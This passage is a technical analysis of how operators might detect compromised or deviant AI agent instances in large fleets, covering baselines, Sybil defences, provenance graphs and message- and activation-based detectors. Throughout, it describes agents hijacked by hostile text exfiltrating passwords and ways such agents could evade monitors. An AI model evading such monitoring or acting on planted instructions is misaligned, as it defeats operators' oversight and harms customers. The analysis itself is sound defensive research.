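The benefit can be large if the task stays the same. In the earlier example of peer groups, task effects with a standard deviation of 0.1 per action kept a deviant instance with a shift of 0.1 only about one standard deviation above its peers. But the effect of an unchanged task is present both before and after the compromise, so it cancels when the operator subtracts the earlier average score from the later one. What remains is the chance variation between actions. If each average covers n actions, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(2/n). In a fleet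 of N instances, a shift of δ then reaches the alarm level of √(2 ln N) when

n = 4 ln N / δ².

For a shift of 0.1 in the coding fleet, this means about 4,600 actions before the compromise and 4,600 after it.

If the instance has changed tasks in the meantime, the task effects no longer cancel. The difference between two task effects has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √2, or about 0.14, so a shift of 0.1 is only 0.7 standard deviations and is harder to detect than in the comparison with peers. Averaging over many earlier tasks would help, but only if the instance has a long enough history.

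The browser experiments suggest that task effects can be large. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained their classifier on one set of Wikipedia questions and tested it on another, macro F1 fell to 41% or 50%. New questions on the same website were enough to make the classifier mistake one model for another. They compared models and didn't test whether an instance's past behaviour could reveal a compromise, but an operator who tried this would face the same problem.

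Memory also makes the baseline harder to define, because an instance with memory is supposed to change. A coding agent might note where a customer keeps its tests, stop searching for them and therefore open fewer files. The agent might also slow down as its context fills up. Lugoloobi and colleagues allowed for this by including a feature that compares the pace of the first and second halves of a session. A false note planted by an attacker causes the same kind of change as a useful note, since in both cases the agent stores something new and then behaves differently.

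Operators can correct for changes that affect the whole fleet by subtracting the average change among an instance's peers from the instance's own change. If a new system prompt makes the whole fleet open 20% more files, an instance that opens 20% more is behaving normally. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to identify six changes within 40 days, and a redesign after 1 March halved the daily number of posts. Without this correction, almost any agent could have looked suspicious that week when compared with its own past. The correction doesn't remove the effects of a task or memory that only one instance has.

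An operator could instead start a new baseline whenever the task changes, but hostile text often arrives with the task, so the new baseline might include the misbehaviour from the beginning. An instance started for a single job has no earlier behaviour to compare against.

For suspicious changes in memory, a variant of the two-sample test might work better. The operator could run isolated copies of the instance on a fixed set of tasks, some copies with its current memory and some with last week's. Everything else would be the same, so a difference in behaviour larger than chance would have to come from the memory. Someone would still have to read the new notes to decide whether they were harmful, and the test would miss an instruction that takes effect only in situations the tasks don't include.

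## Can Sybil defences based on social graphs find a deviant instance?

Sybil defences based on social graphs can expose large groups of fake accounts, but they can't find a legitimate instance that hostile text has compromised. They flag accounts with few links to honest members, and a compromised instance keeps all its links. A graph of owners, payments and machines is more useful because it can reveal unauthorised instances, or one company posing as many.

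### Why identities are hard to keep distinct

Douceur considers a network whose members know one another only through messages. If no authority vouches for identities, a member can test each newcomer directly or rely on the word of existing members, but neither method works well.

A direct test must require something that one computer couldn't do under two names at once, such as solving a hard puzzle or storing a large file. But the weakest honest computer must be able to pass, so an attacker with 1,000 times its resources can pose as 1,000 members. If members don't test everyone at the same time, the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another and create as many identities as it likes.

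Suppose instead that a newcomer needs 100 existing members to vouch for it. An attacker who already has 100 identities can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker with one ordinary computer can exploit this rule if members don't coordinate their tests. In a network of 100,000 honest members, the attacker can divide the members into 1,000 groups of 100 and pass each group's test under a different name. Each name has 100 honest vouchers, so the attacker gets 1,000 accepted identities.

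It is especially unsafe to assume that AI agents have equal resources, because one participant may own a data centre and another a laptop. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems that one organisation governs, shared platforms where several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. Douceur's result matters most in open environments.

### How SybilRank works

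Social-graph defences assume that creating fake identities (Sybils) is easier than winning real people's trust. In *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2008), a link means that two people, such as colleagues or relatives, know and trust each other. They also agree on a secret key outside the network, for example by phone. An attacker can create a million Sybils and link them to one another, but must deceive a real person to create each link between a Sybil and an honest member, called an attack edge. If a large group of Sybils has only a few attack edges, these form a bottleneck between the group and everyone else.

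SybilRank, which Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012) presented in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, finds the accounts on the far side of this bottleneck:

1. Staff check some accounts by hand and choose honest ones as seeds. The seeds share a fixed amount of trust equally.
2. In each round, every account divides all its trust equally among its friends and receives a share of theirs. The number of rounds is proportional to the logarithm of the number of accounts.
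3. SybilRank divides each account's final trust by its number of friends.
4. It ranks the accounts by the result, and staff inspect them from the bottom up.

If deg(u) is the number of friends that account u has, the trust of account v after round i is

T_i(v) = the sum of T_(i−1)(u) / deg(u) over all friends u of v.

This is the same as following many random walks that start at the seeds and move to a random friend at each step. A short walk rarely crosses the bottleneck, so little trust reaches the Sybils.

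A graph of nine accounts, based on an example from Cao and colleagues, shows the effect. Accounts A to E are honest, and W to Z are Sybils. The honest friendships are A–B, A–C, A–D, B–E, C–D and C–E. The Sybil links are W–X, W–Y, X–Y, X–Z and Y–Z, and the only attack edge is E–W. A and B are the seeds, with 324 units of trust each.

In the first round, A gives 108 units to each of its three friends, and B gives 162 to each of its two. E now has 162 units. In the second round, E passes 54 of them to W, which is the first trust to cross the attack edge.

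| Account | Friends | Trust at start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 4 rounds | Final trust per friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (seed) | 3 | 324 | 162 | 144 | 131 | 43.7 |
| B (seed) | 2 | 324 | 108 | 108 | 93 | 46.5 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 108 | 162 | 144 | 48.0 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 108 | 90 | 92 | 46.0 |
| E | 3 | 0 | 162 | 90 | 90 | 30.0 |
| W (Sybil) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 54 | 54 | 18.0 |
| X (Sybil) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 5.3 |
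| Y (Sybil) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 5.3 |
| Z (Sybil) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 6.0 |

After four rounds, every honest account ranks above every Sybil. C has far more trust than D mainly because it has more friends, and dividing by the number of friends removes this unfair advantage. The rounds have to stop early, because trust would eventually spread until every account had 27 units per friend, and the ranking would be useless.

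### What the guarantees promise

SybilGuard and its successor SybilLimit have no central operator, so each member decides for itself whom to accept. In SybilGuard, two members each send random routes through the network, and one accepts the other if their routes cross. Each member forwards routes by a fixed rule, so two routes that take the same link in the same direction stay together after that. All the Sybils behind one attack edge must therefore share a single path into the honest region. That path has a limited number of places, which limits how many of these Sybils can be accepted.

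*SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, 2008) greatly reduced that number. The table gives the guarantees for a network with n honest members, omitting constant factors.

| Method | Sybils that can get through per attack edge | In experiments with a million honest members |
|---|---|---|
| SybilGuard | √n × log n | About 2,000, but no limit above roughly 15,000 attack edges |
| SybilLimit | log n | About 10, for up to roughly 100,000 attack edges |
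| SybilRank | log n ranked above honest members | Not reported |

To outnumber a million honest members, an attacker would need about 500 attack edges against SybilGuard but nearly 100,000 against SybilLimit.

These guarantees assume that attack edges are few and that the honest region is "fast mixing", meaning that a random walk's position becomes nearly independent of its starting point after a number of steps proportional to log n. An honest region made up of separate communities may not be fast mixing, because a walk can stay in one community for a long time. An honest community without a seed could then look much like a group of Sybils.

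Yu and colleagues tested three real networks with up to nearly a million members and found that walks of 10 to 20 steps were enough. Cao and colleagues cite later measurements in which some networks mixed more slowly than expected. SybilRank needs only a weaker condition, that walks spread through the honest region faster than through the whole graph. It also places seeds in every large community. Its guarantee assumes that attackers place attack edges at random, and in simulations its accuracy fell when those edges were close to a seed.

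None of these methods is guaranteed to exclude every Sybil. Yu and colleagues prove that any defence based on mixing time must accept at least a constant number of Sybils per attack edge. Accepting a few is tolerable when the danger is a large number of fake voters, but an operator looking for one deviant instance needs a defence that accepts none.

### The trial at Tuenti

The best practical evidence for SybilRank comes from Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network. Fourteen full-time employees there checked accounts that users had reported, and only about 5% of those accounts were fake. Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank on a snapshot from August 2011, with 11 million accounts and 1.4 billion links. They found 25 communities, each with more than 100,000 members, and checked four accounts in each as possible seeds.

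The researchers inspected 2,000 accounts at the bottom of the ranking, and all were fake. They then checked a random 100 from each block of 50,000 accounts. Nearly all in the lowest block were fake, as were about 90% in the lowest 200,000. Higher up, the share dropped abruptly to about 50% and then 10%. The researchers estimate that staff could find 180,000 fake accounts in 570 hours using the ranking, compared with 10,300 hours using user reports.

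They attribute the abrupt drop to fake accounts that had befriended many real users. They also estimated how many fakes SybilRank missed but couldn't publish the number for confidentiality reasons. The trial is good evidence of high precision near the bottom of the list, but it doesn't show what share of the fakes SybilRank caught.

The conditions were also favourable. People could join Tuenti only by invitation, so every fake account started with at least one link. The researchers excluded very new accounts, because new users have few friends and would look suspicious. In a fleet, the same exclusion could cover most instances, since many exist only for one short task.

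The base rate was also much higher. If the lowest 200,000 accounts included 180,000 fakes, at least 1.6% of all accounts were fake, which is about 160 times the share of deviant instances in the coding fleet.

### Real Sybils and real communities

Viswanath, Post and colleagues found in *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (2010) that several of the earlier methods, despite large differences in design, all work by finding the community around a trusted member. This makes them weaker in networks with clearly separate communities, where honest people outside the trusted member's community are hard to tell from Sybils. An attacker can weaken them further by aiming for links inside that community.

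Real Sybils also may not form a group. In *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2014) studied fake accounts that Renren, a Chinese social network, had identified. According to Cao and colleagues, an analysis of 660,000 of these Sybils found no tight-knit communities, and 70% of the fakes that Renren detected had no links to other fakes. Cao and colleagues consider Tuenti different because of its invitations, and many of the fakes that SybilRank found there were linked to one another.

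A small change to the nine-account example shows why isolated fakes are a problem. Suppose X, Y and Z don't exist, and W has persuaded B and D to accept it instead of E. After four rounds, W has 37 units of trust per friend, the same as the honest account E. All of W's links are now attack edges, so there is no group of fakes connected to the honest accounts by only a few links, which is the pattern SybilRank detects.

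In a 2013 review, Alvisi and colleagues argued that a defence should help a member list trustworthy accounts nearby, without trying to sort the whole network into honest and fake.

*Integro* also uses information about how people behave to predict which real users are likely to accept fake friends. It gives those users' links less weight, so that less trust flows through them to fakes. The prediction only has to be better than random. Boshmaf (2016) reports that Integro's precision at Tuenti was up to ten times SybilRank's.

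*Friend or Faux* (2020) describes SybilEdge, which can judge whether a new Facebook account is fake after only a few friend requests. It relies on people responding differently to requests from fake and real accounts. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random fake account as more suspicious than a random real one, was above 0.9.

This is an impressive result for accounts with so little history, but it wouldn't be enough for the coding fleet. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, an AUC of 0.9 means their averages are about 1.8 standard deviations apart, far short of the 4.8 needed to stand out in that fleet.

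### Why trust doesn't transfer to a fleet

Many fleets have no social graph to analyse. Coding agents that work separately for different customers may never contact one another. If an operator chose a few as trusted seeds, no trust could spread from them, and every other instance would score zero.

Where agents do interact, links between them are easy to form. Getting 100 people to trust a stranger takes effort, but a program can exchange messages with 100 agents in a minute. SybilLimit accepts about ten Sybils per attack edge, so those 100 links would let in about 1,000. Copies of one agent may be especially easy targets, since a message that persuades one to cooperate will probably persuade many others.

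A compromised instance doesn't need new links to keep a high score. If hostile text compromised account C in the nine-account example, C would still have the highest score in the graph, because the score depends only on which accounts are linked, and those links would be unchanged.

Yu and colleagues count a compromised member as a Sybil, but this doesn't help find it. All of its links to honest members become attack edges, and each attack edge can let more Sybils through. SybilGuard suggests limiting members to about 30 friends so that compromising a popular one does less damage. Even with that limit, ten compromised instances could have 300 attack edges. SybilLimit could then let through about 3,000 Sybils, so its guarantee would still hold if all ten went undetected.

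Integro's idea of predicting victims might be easier to adapt. Instances with the same weights are probably about equally easy to deceive, but those that open outside emails or public web pages are likely to face more attempts, so an operator could check them more often. These predictions wouldn't identify which instance had been compromised.

### When agents rank one another

Calls between agents might substitute for friendships. In a marketplace where agents hire other agents, a call is a sort of recommendation, since the caller presumably chooses an agent it predicts will do well. Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose a ranking, AgentRank-UC, that combines how often agents call one another with how well the work turns out.

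The usage part resembles PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages. An agent's usage score is

x_j = α × (the sum over all agents i of x_i × the share of i's calls that go to j) + (1 − α) × v_j.

Here α is a number between 0 and 1, and v_j is a baseline that every agent receives, even one that receives no calls. A call from a high-ranking agent counts for more. A second score works the same way but gives more weight to calls with good results. The final ranking is the product of the two scores, each raised to a chosen power.

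Krishanamachari and Rajesh tested this in a simulation with a clique of five to ten Sybils that mostly called one another. The Sybils did mediocre work and were slightly slower and riskier than average. After 36 rounds, the researchers measured the clique's share of the total ranking score on each of three types of task.

| Ranking based on | Clique's share of the total score |
|---|---|
| Usage alone | 14–17% |
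| Usage and results (AgentRank-UC) | 11–12% |
| Results alone | 8–9% |
| Observed success rates, without a graph | 6–7% |

AgentRank-UC resisted the clique better than usage alone, as the researchers say, but results alone did even better on every task. Adding usage gave the Sybils a way to raise their scores. If this experiment had 100 agents, like the others, the clique made up 5–10% of the population, so AgentRank-UC still gave it more than its proportional share.

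The simulation also favoured the ranking, because the outcome of each call depended on the agent's true ability. In a real marketplace the caller reports the outcome, so Sybils could give one another perfect marks. The researchers' proof that a clique can't take over the combined ranking assumes that collusion doesn't improve the clique's results score. Their protocol includes signed reports, optional confirmation from the agent that received the call, and random audits of 1–5% of the links between agents. But signatures and confirmations are little help when both agents belong to the attacker, so the defence depends mostly on the audits.

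The proven limit on the usage score is also weak. A clique that receives a share v of the baseline can obtain at most α + (1 − α)v of the total score. If α is 0.85, a common choice for PageRank, and the clique receives 10% of the baseline, the limit is 86.5% of the total.

The baseline rewards creating identities. It exists so that good newcomers aren't invisible, but fake newcomers receive it too. If an attacker adds 900 Sybils to a marketplace of 100 honest agents and everyone has the same baseline, the Sybils get at least 13.5% of the usage score even if they receive no calls. SybilRank deliberately has no such baseline, because it would give trust to Sybils in every round.

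Krishanamachari and Rajesh suggest giving verified agents larger baselines and increasing new agents' influence gradually. Verification would help, but it requires an authority, which an open network lacks. The ranking would also do little to expose a compromised agent that finishes its tasks well but also steals passwords, since its callers would keep reporting good results.

### Owners, payments and machines

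An operator or marketplace can build a different graph from facts that are harder to fake than a friendly exchange. This graph connects each instance to its owner, payment account, credential and machine, and to the files and servers it uses. Cao and colleagues describe a precedent, BotGraph, which found spam accounts on webmail services by linking accounts whose controllers used the same IP addresses.

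A resource that many instances use is weak evidence of who controls any one of them, so the graph should give rare resources more weight. Search engines often weight a word by the logarithm of how rare it is, and the same formula works here. If k of N instances share a resource, its weight is ln(N/k). In a population of 100,000, a cloud service that 80,000 instances use has a weight of 0.2, while a payment account that 40 instances share has a weight of 7.8.

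Different links expose different problems:

| Link from an instance to | Suspicious pattern | What it may expose | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person or agent that started it | No record of who started it | An unauthorised instance | A gap in the log |
| Payment account | Many supposedly independent agents share one account | One party running many identities | A reseller that pays for its clients |
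| Credential | One key is in use on two machines | An impostor with a stolen key | The operator is moving an instance to a new machine |
| Machine or IP address | Many supposedly independent agents run in one place | One party running many identities | Unrelated customers of the same cloud company |
| Outside server or file | Instances with unrelated tasks use the same unfamiliar one | Compromised or colluding instances | A new software library |

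Within a fleet, the most useful check is for missing links. Every authorised coding agent should have a chain of records leading back to an engineer or a customer's order. A sub-agent that keeps running after the operator has stopped its supervisor would still have a start record, but its chain would lead to an instance that is no longer active. This check needs no estimate of normal behaviour and can also work for an instance that has just started, which SybilRank would have to exclude.

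The number of instances an agent has started is a weaker clue. Yu and colleagues discuss a similar idea for peer-to-peer networks, where a defence would trace Sybils to the few malicious users who introduced them. They point out that an honest user can also introduce many others, directly or indirectly. In the coding fleet, an agent with 5,000 descendants may simply have a large job.

For an outsider, the main benefit is a better count of the parties involved. Suppose 1,000 agents review a product in a marketplace, and 600 of them share one payment account while the other 400 each have their own. If the marketplace treats each payer as one reviewer, the 600 votes become one vote among 401. On Moltbook, where registered agents far outnumbered owners, grouping by owner would have changed the numbers even more. An attacker can open more payment accounts to get around this, but each extra identity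 then takes some money or effort.

Douceur's analysis still applies, because a richer attacker can buy more identities. He also warns that a system that tells participants apart by their addresses or hardware keys depends on whoever issues them, and that a change made to them for an unrelated reason can break the defence. His example is a privacy feature of newer internet addresses, which weakened a storage system that identified computers by their addresses.

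Outsiders also need owners to be willing and able to prove their identity. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a blockchain, a shared public ledger, to link the responsible user, the agent's code and an accountable identity. This could expose an impostor that runs different code under a trusted name, but not a compromised instance. The researchers measured how much computing the identity checks require, but haven't tested them in a complete working network.

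Common standards are at an early stage too. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, found that only two of 13 standards written specifically for AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain were final. Registries may make agents easier to identify, but an owner who can register freely under several names can still pose as several parties.

A graph has the best chance of finding compromised instances through the resources they share. If the ten deviant coding agents work for ten different customers but all send passwords to the same unfamiliar server, that server has a weight of 9.2 and only ten neighbours. An investigator could stop those ten instances without knowing what was in the messages.

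The graph has to be detailed enough to separate such a group from the rest of the fleet. In OpenAI's July incident, linking agents to the package store Artifactory as a whole would have connected the message board's users with every other agent that installed software from it. Linking agents to individual files could have picked out the group that kept returning to the same notes.

An attacker can avoid forming such a group by giving each compromised instance its own server. Every customer's code may already connect to a few servers that no other customer uses, so ten more would be hard to notice.

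## Can messages between agents reveal which one is compromised?

Messages can reveal a compromised agent when a small group works on the same question and most of the group is honest. In experiments with groups of about eight, the best detectors identified most of the agents that researchers had turned against the rest. Messages provide much less evidence in the coding fleet, because most instances have different tasks and never write to one another.

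### How a message detector works

In a typical experiment, several agents answer the same question and then discuss it for three rounds. In each round, an agent reads its neighbours' answers and revises its own. The researchers choose each agent's neighbours, for example by arranging the agents in a chain or around one central agent. They compromise a few agents by changing their prompts, planting instructions in their tools' output or putting false information in their memories.

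A few bad agents can mislead many others. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the share of agents that gave wrong or malicious answers. In randomly linked groups running DeepSeek-V3, this share rose from 24% at the start to 47%, 70% and 76% after the first, second and third rounds of discussion. These figures include honest mistakes, but the increase came from the discussion.

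Most detectors use a form of graph anomaly detection, which means searching a network for unusual members:

1. A small language model turns each agent's messages into a vector, much as Hodoscope does with its summaries of actions.
2. The detector builds a graph with agents as nodes and messages as links.
3. A graph neural network combines each agent's vector with those of its neighbours.
4. The detector gives each agent an anomaly score.
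5. It cuts the links from the highest-scoring agents, so that the others don't read them in the next round.

The third step considers each agent's answer alongside its neighbours' answers. If an agent keeps arguing for Arkansas when its neighbours all think that an aristocratic fox hunter probably lives in England, the disagreement is more informative than the answer alone.

### Detectors with and without labelled attacks

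G-Safeguard learns from conversations in which researchers have labelled the attackers, and it works well if the next attack resembles the labelled ones. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *BlindGuard* that G-Safeguard's AUC was 94–100% on types of attack it had trained on. But when it was trained on altered prompts and tested on poisoned memories, its AUC was only 60–64%, where guessing would score 50%.

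BlindGuard, the researchers' own detector, trains only on normal conversations. It takes the vectors of some honest agents, shifts each one in a random direction, and learns to separate the shifted vectors from the rest. The shifted vectors only roughly imitate real attackers, which push the discussion in a particular direction. BlindGuard scored 73–79% on the poisoned memories that G-Safeguard had not trained on. Across all the main tests, its AUC ranged from 60% to 94%.

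Each of those tests had three compromised agents, and BlindGuard always flagged three. The spacing of the reported scores suggests that the groups had eight members and that the researchers calculated the AUC from the three flags. If so, an AUC of 60% means about half of the flags were correct, and 94% means about 92% were. Flags placed at random would be correct 37.5% of the time.

BlindGuard detects unusual text, which honest agents can produce and compromised agents can avoid. On a question about how likely a boy was to have to hand in his homework, some compromised agents escaped detection by staying on the subject and adding plausible doubts, such as that substitute teachers often collect homework anyway. Some honest agents looked suspicious because they made an extra assumption or set out their calculation in an unusual format.

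*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) also uses no labels, but it gives each agent a new node in every round. Its network compresses and reconstructs the conversation so far, on the assumption that abnormal messages are harder to reconstruct. It removes the agent with the largest reconstruction error and continues training on the others. The method is also meant to catch messages that an attacker alters in transit between agents. An investigator who had only the received version of such a message would blame an honest sender, so operators should log messages at both ends.

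*Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents XG-Guard, which examines individual tokens as well as whole messages. A harmful instruction may take up only a few words of a long, ordinary reply, and a single vector for the whole reply can hide it. In tests much like BlindGuard's, XG-Guard's AUC was 87–99.6%. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen compromised agent gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal one. XG-Guard can also highlight the words that raised the score, such as "find the personal details", which gives a human investigator somewhere to start, though it sometimes highlights punctuation marks instead.

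### When the average includes the attackers

XG-Guard compares each agent with a prototype, the average of all the agents in the conversation. BlindGuard bases its score on an agent's average similarity to the others, which is nearly the same comparison. The compromised agents are part of the average, which weakens the comparison.

Suppose all the honest agents have the same vector, and a share f of the group is compromised and lies at distance d from them. The group's average is then fd from the honest agents and (1 − f)d from the compromised ones. The difference between these distances is (1 − 2f)d, which shrinks to zero when half of the group is compromised.

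For a group of eight with d = 8, the distances are:

| Compromised agents | Distance of compromised agents from the average | Distance of honest agents from the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 |

With three compromised agents, only a quarter of the original separation is left, and with five, the honest agents look like the deviants. In the groups running DeepSeek-V3, bad answers rose from 24% to 70% within two rounds, so a detector that waited two rounds might have cut off the agents that were still right. On the message board that OpenAI's agents used in July, over 90% of the established users joined the attack. If d is the distance between attackers and abstainers, the attackers would have been at most 0.1d from the average and the abstainers at least 0.9d.

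The calculation assumes that the compromised agents all move in the same direction, as they would if they argued for the same wrong answer. If three of the eight moved in unrelated (perpendicular) directions, those three would each be about 7.1 from the average and the honest agents only about 1.7. Instances that all read the same hostile text are therefore harder to find this way than instances with unrelated faults.

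A contaminated prototype probably explains one of XG-Guard's test results. When Pan and colleagues simply averaged the token and message scores, the AUC on tool attacks fell from about 99% to 48%, no better than guessing. They attribute such failures to attackers' wording dominating the token prototype. The full version weights the token scores by their covariance with the message scores, so token scores count in reverse when the two disagree, which helps only if the message scores are right.

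An operator could replace the average with a median, which in this simple example represents the honest agents until half of the group is compromised. The operator could also build the prototype from agents outside the conversation.

### Reading internal states instead of messages

*When Agents Go Rogue* takes the second approach. Its detector, AcMAS, gets its prototype from runs known to be clean, then measures the angle between that prototype and the model's last-layer activations when the agent produces the final token of its reply. AcMAS doesn't need a graph or a second agent.

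Graph detectors usually compare answers from the same round, but many real systems have no rounds. One agent may have replied three times while its neighbour is still waiting for a file, so the graph mixes old messages with new ones. The table compares the detectors' F1 scores with and without rounds.

| Detector | F1 when agents act in rounds | F1 when they don't |
|---|---|---|
| AcMAS | 0.93–0.95 | 0.92–0.94 |
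| G-Safeguard | 0.69–0.74 | 0.41–0.46 |
| BlindGuard | 0.54–0.58 | 0.31–0.35 |

The paper's main comparison for agents that don't act in rounds is 0.93 against 0.38, but 0.38 appears to be the average of G-Safeguard and BlindGuard. G-Safeguard alone averaged 0.43, so the advantage is still large.

Detection with a clean prototype should work even when half or more of the agents are compromised, but the updates between rounds can contaminate the prototype. AcMAS's F1 score stayed above 0.90 until half of the agents were compromised, then declined. Removing the updates lowered F1 from 0.95 to 0.87 in one test, so they seem worth the risk of contamination in small groups.

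Reading activations adds only about 0.2% to the time the model takes to reply, but the operator needs access to the model's internals. A company that rents its model through another company's interface doesn't have that access and would have to ask the provider to run the detector.

### A model that watches the others

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model as an overseer and represents the system as a graph of agents and tools, where each link records the time and contents of a message or tool call. The overseer first maps which interactions the system's design allows, then compares that map with what the agents do. It can flag an agent that calls a tool outside its role and follow a chain of harmless-looking steps across several agents to a harmful result.

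He and colleagues tried this on an email assistant and on Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose agent system, and left larger benchmarks to future work. Two case studies can't establish a false-alarm rate. The researchers also assume that nobody has compromised the overseer, which is a strong assumption because the overseer reads the same messages as the agents it watches, including any hostile instructions in them.

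The check against permitted tools is probably the most useful part for a fleet operator. It works on a single instance without a peer group, and it can be an ordinary rule, so persuasive wording in a message can't change the result.

### How large the groups were and how obvious the attacks

| Detector | What it needs | Agents per group | Compromised | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | Labelled attacks | About 8 | 3 | AUC of 94–100% on familiar types of attack |
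| BlindGuard | Normal conversations | About 8 | 3 | AUC of 60–94% |
| XG-Guard | Normal conversations | About 8 | 3 | AUC of 87–99.6% |
| AcMAS | Clean runs and access to activations | 8–80 | 0–40% | F1 of 0.92–0.95, with 4–7% of honest agents flagged |

The base rate in most of these tests was therefore more than a third, compared with one in 10,000 in the coding fleet. Always flagging three agents also requires knowing the number of attackers in advance. Miao and colleagues tried a fixed threshold instead, which worked about as well in most cases, but in two of the eight the share of bad answers rose from about 9% to over 15%.

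Many of the attacks were blatant. Wang and colleagues' prompts for G-Safeguard told attackers to persuade the other agents that a supplied answer was correct or, in arithmetic problems, to contradict the others even when the others were right. For tool attacks, the prompt called the agent an attacker and told it to pass on any instruction hidden in a tool's output. Honest agents had quite different prompts. In the coding fleet, hostile text would usually reach an instance with the same system prompt as all the others, and that instance would have no reason to argue with them.

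*When Agents Go Rogue* used a harder test, in which the planted text imitates ordinary writing. But one of its examples of poisoned memory still stands out, because it moves Groundhog Day to 15 March in an alternate universe.

Some experiments use larger groups, but they mostly measure how far bad answers spread. G-Safeguard, trained on groups of eight, reduced the share of bad answers among 65 agents from 51% to 12%. This is a good result for a defence, but it doesn't show how many of the flagged agents were compromised. In one of BlindGuard's tests, the detector wrongly flagged the honest agent at the centre of a star-shaped network. Cutting that agent's links still stopped the attack, because every message had to pass through it.

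False alarms can be just as hard to notice. When Miao and colleagues ran BlindGuard on groups with no attackers, the groups' accuracy stayed within two percentage points of its usual level. Losing a few honest agents rarely changes the outcome of a majority vote.

### What this means for instances that work alone

The difficulty in the coding fleet is the low base rate, with only ten deviant instances in 100,000. At AcMAS's false-alarm rate of 4–7%, one check of the fleet would produce 4,000–7,000 false alarms and at most ten correct ones. For even half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be at least 400 times lower. Contamination of the average is hardly a problem, because ten deviants barely move it and keep 99.99% of their distance from it.

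A graph detector also has no neighbours to compare when instances don't exchange messages. It can still compare each instance with the whole group, and that comparison may account for much of the detector's accuracy in the experiments. When Miao and colleagues scored agents on plain text vectors, without BlindGuard's trained network, the AUC on altered prompts was 66–78%, compared with 75–86% for the full detector. But comparing each agent with the whole group made sense only because every agent was answering the same question.

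Internal states depend on the task too. When AcMAS applied a prototype built from common-sense questions to tasks with tools, the prototype flagged every honest agent. AcMAS had to add 300 clean runs of the new task to bring the false-alarm rate down to 7%, although it estimates that a new prototype needs only 50–100. By that estimate, a fleet with 500 kinds of task would need 25,000–50,000 runs that somebody had good reason to think were clean, and more whenever the model changed.

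An operator could create a comparison group for risky decisions only. For example, before an instance sends data to a new server, the operator could ask seven fresh instances whether the customer's request calls for it. The fresh instances shouldn't read the customer's files, because hostile text there could compromise all of them and make the deviant instance look normal. This check seems promising for rare, dangerous actions, but these experiments don't show how often honest instances would disagree.

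Some agents in a fleet do exchange messages, such as a supervising agent and the sub-agents it starts for one large job. Message detectors suit these groups better than instances that work alone, but wrongly stopping an agent does more harm in a group. When an operator wrongly stops an instance that works alone, only that instance's job is lost. In one test in *When Agents Go Rogue*, five agents with different roles answered questions together, and cutting off suspects reduced the share of completed tasks from 96% to 68%. AcMAS avoids this by moving a flagged agent's activations back towards the prototype and having it reply again.

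Messages may be most useful after another method has raised an alarm. If a credential check exposes one sub-agent, the operator can use the message log to list every agent that read its output, then trace the bad instruction back to where it first appeared. This search starts from a known case, so it needs neither a prototype nor an estimate of normal behaviour. It can also distinguish the agent that first read the hostile text from those that accepted it from another agent, which an anomaly score at the end of the conversation can't reliably do.

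## How can coordination be told apart from the likeness of copies?

Copies of one agent behave alike even when they have no contact, so likeness alone is no evidence of coordination. An operator first has to estimate how alike honest copies would be with the same task and inputs, then look for likeness beyond that. Reading what the instances wrote also helps, because on the German wiki a timing test missed coordination that was obvious from the agents' messages. These methods find groups, so they do little to expose a deviant instance working alone.

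### How investigators find coordinated accounts

Investigators of influence campaigns look for accounts that have more in common than unrelated people would. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general method:

1. Choose a behaviour that would be suspicious if several accounts shared it, such as posting the same images.
2. Link each account to the images it posted.
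3. Link accounts to one another, and give each link a weight for how similar the two accounts' images are.
4. Keep only the strongest links, often the top 0.5% or 1%, and treat accounts that are still connected as a group.

A common weight is the Jaccard similarity, the number of items both accounts used divided by the number that either used. If two accounts each post ten images and have eight in common, their similarity is 8/12, or 0.67. Some versions also give popular items less weight.

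In tweets about the 2019 Hong Kong protests, this method picked out 315 of 2,945 accounts, in three groups. In another test, Pacheco and colleagues linked accounts that had posted the same sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day. The largest group on one day had 404 accounts, which had all posted through an app that sent President Trump a message after each gun death. Their owners had presumably just signed up for the app. The method correctly found that the accounts behaved alike, but they did so because they used the same software, as every member of a fleet does.

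SynchroTrap, described by Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, also uses the timing of actions. It counts two actions as a match if they involve the same object, such as a page or an IP address, and happen within a set time of each other, for example an hour. It computes the Jaccard similarity of two accounts from their matching actions, groups similar accounts, and flags groups above a chosen size. In one month at Facebook and Instagram, it found more than two million malicious accounts in 1,156 campaigns. Security specialists checked a random sample and judged more than 99% of the flags correct.

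The researchers suggest that attackers' accounts act together because attackers have few machines and tight deadlines. Ordinary users have no such reason to act together. According to *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023), the core assumption of coordination detection is that genuine users act independently and have little in common. This is only roughly true even among people. Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disinformation*, point out that many people may post about the same event at once without planning to.

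### Why copies look coordinated when they aren't

The assumption fails in the coding fleet. Thousands of honest instances install the same packages from the same server within the same hour, so SynchroTrap could put most of the fleet in one group.

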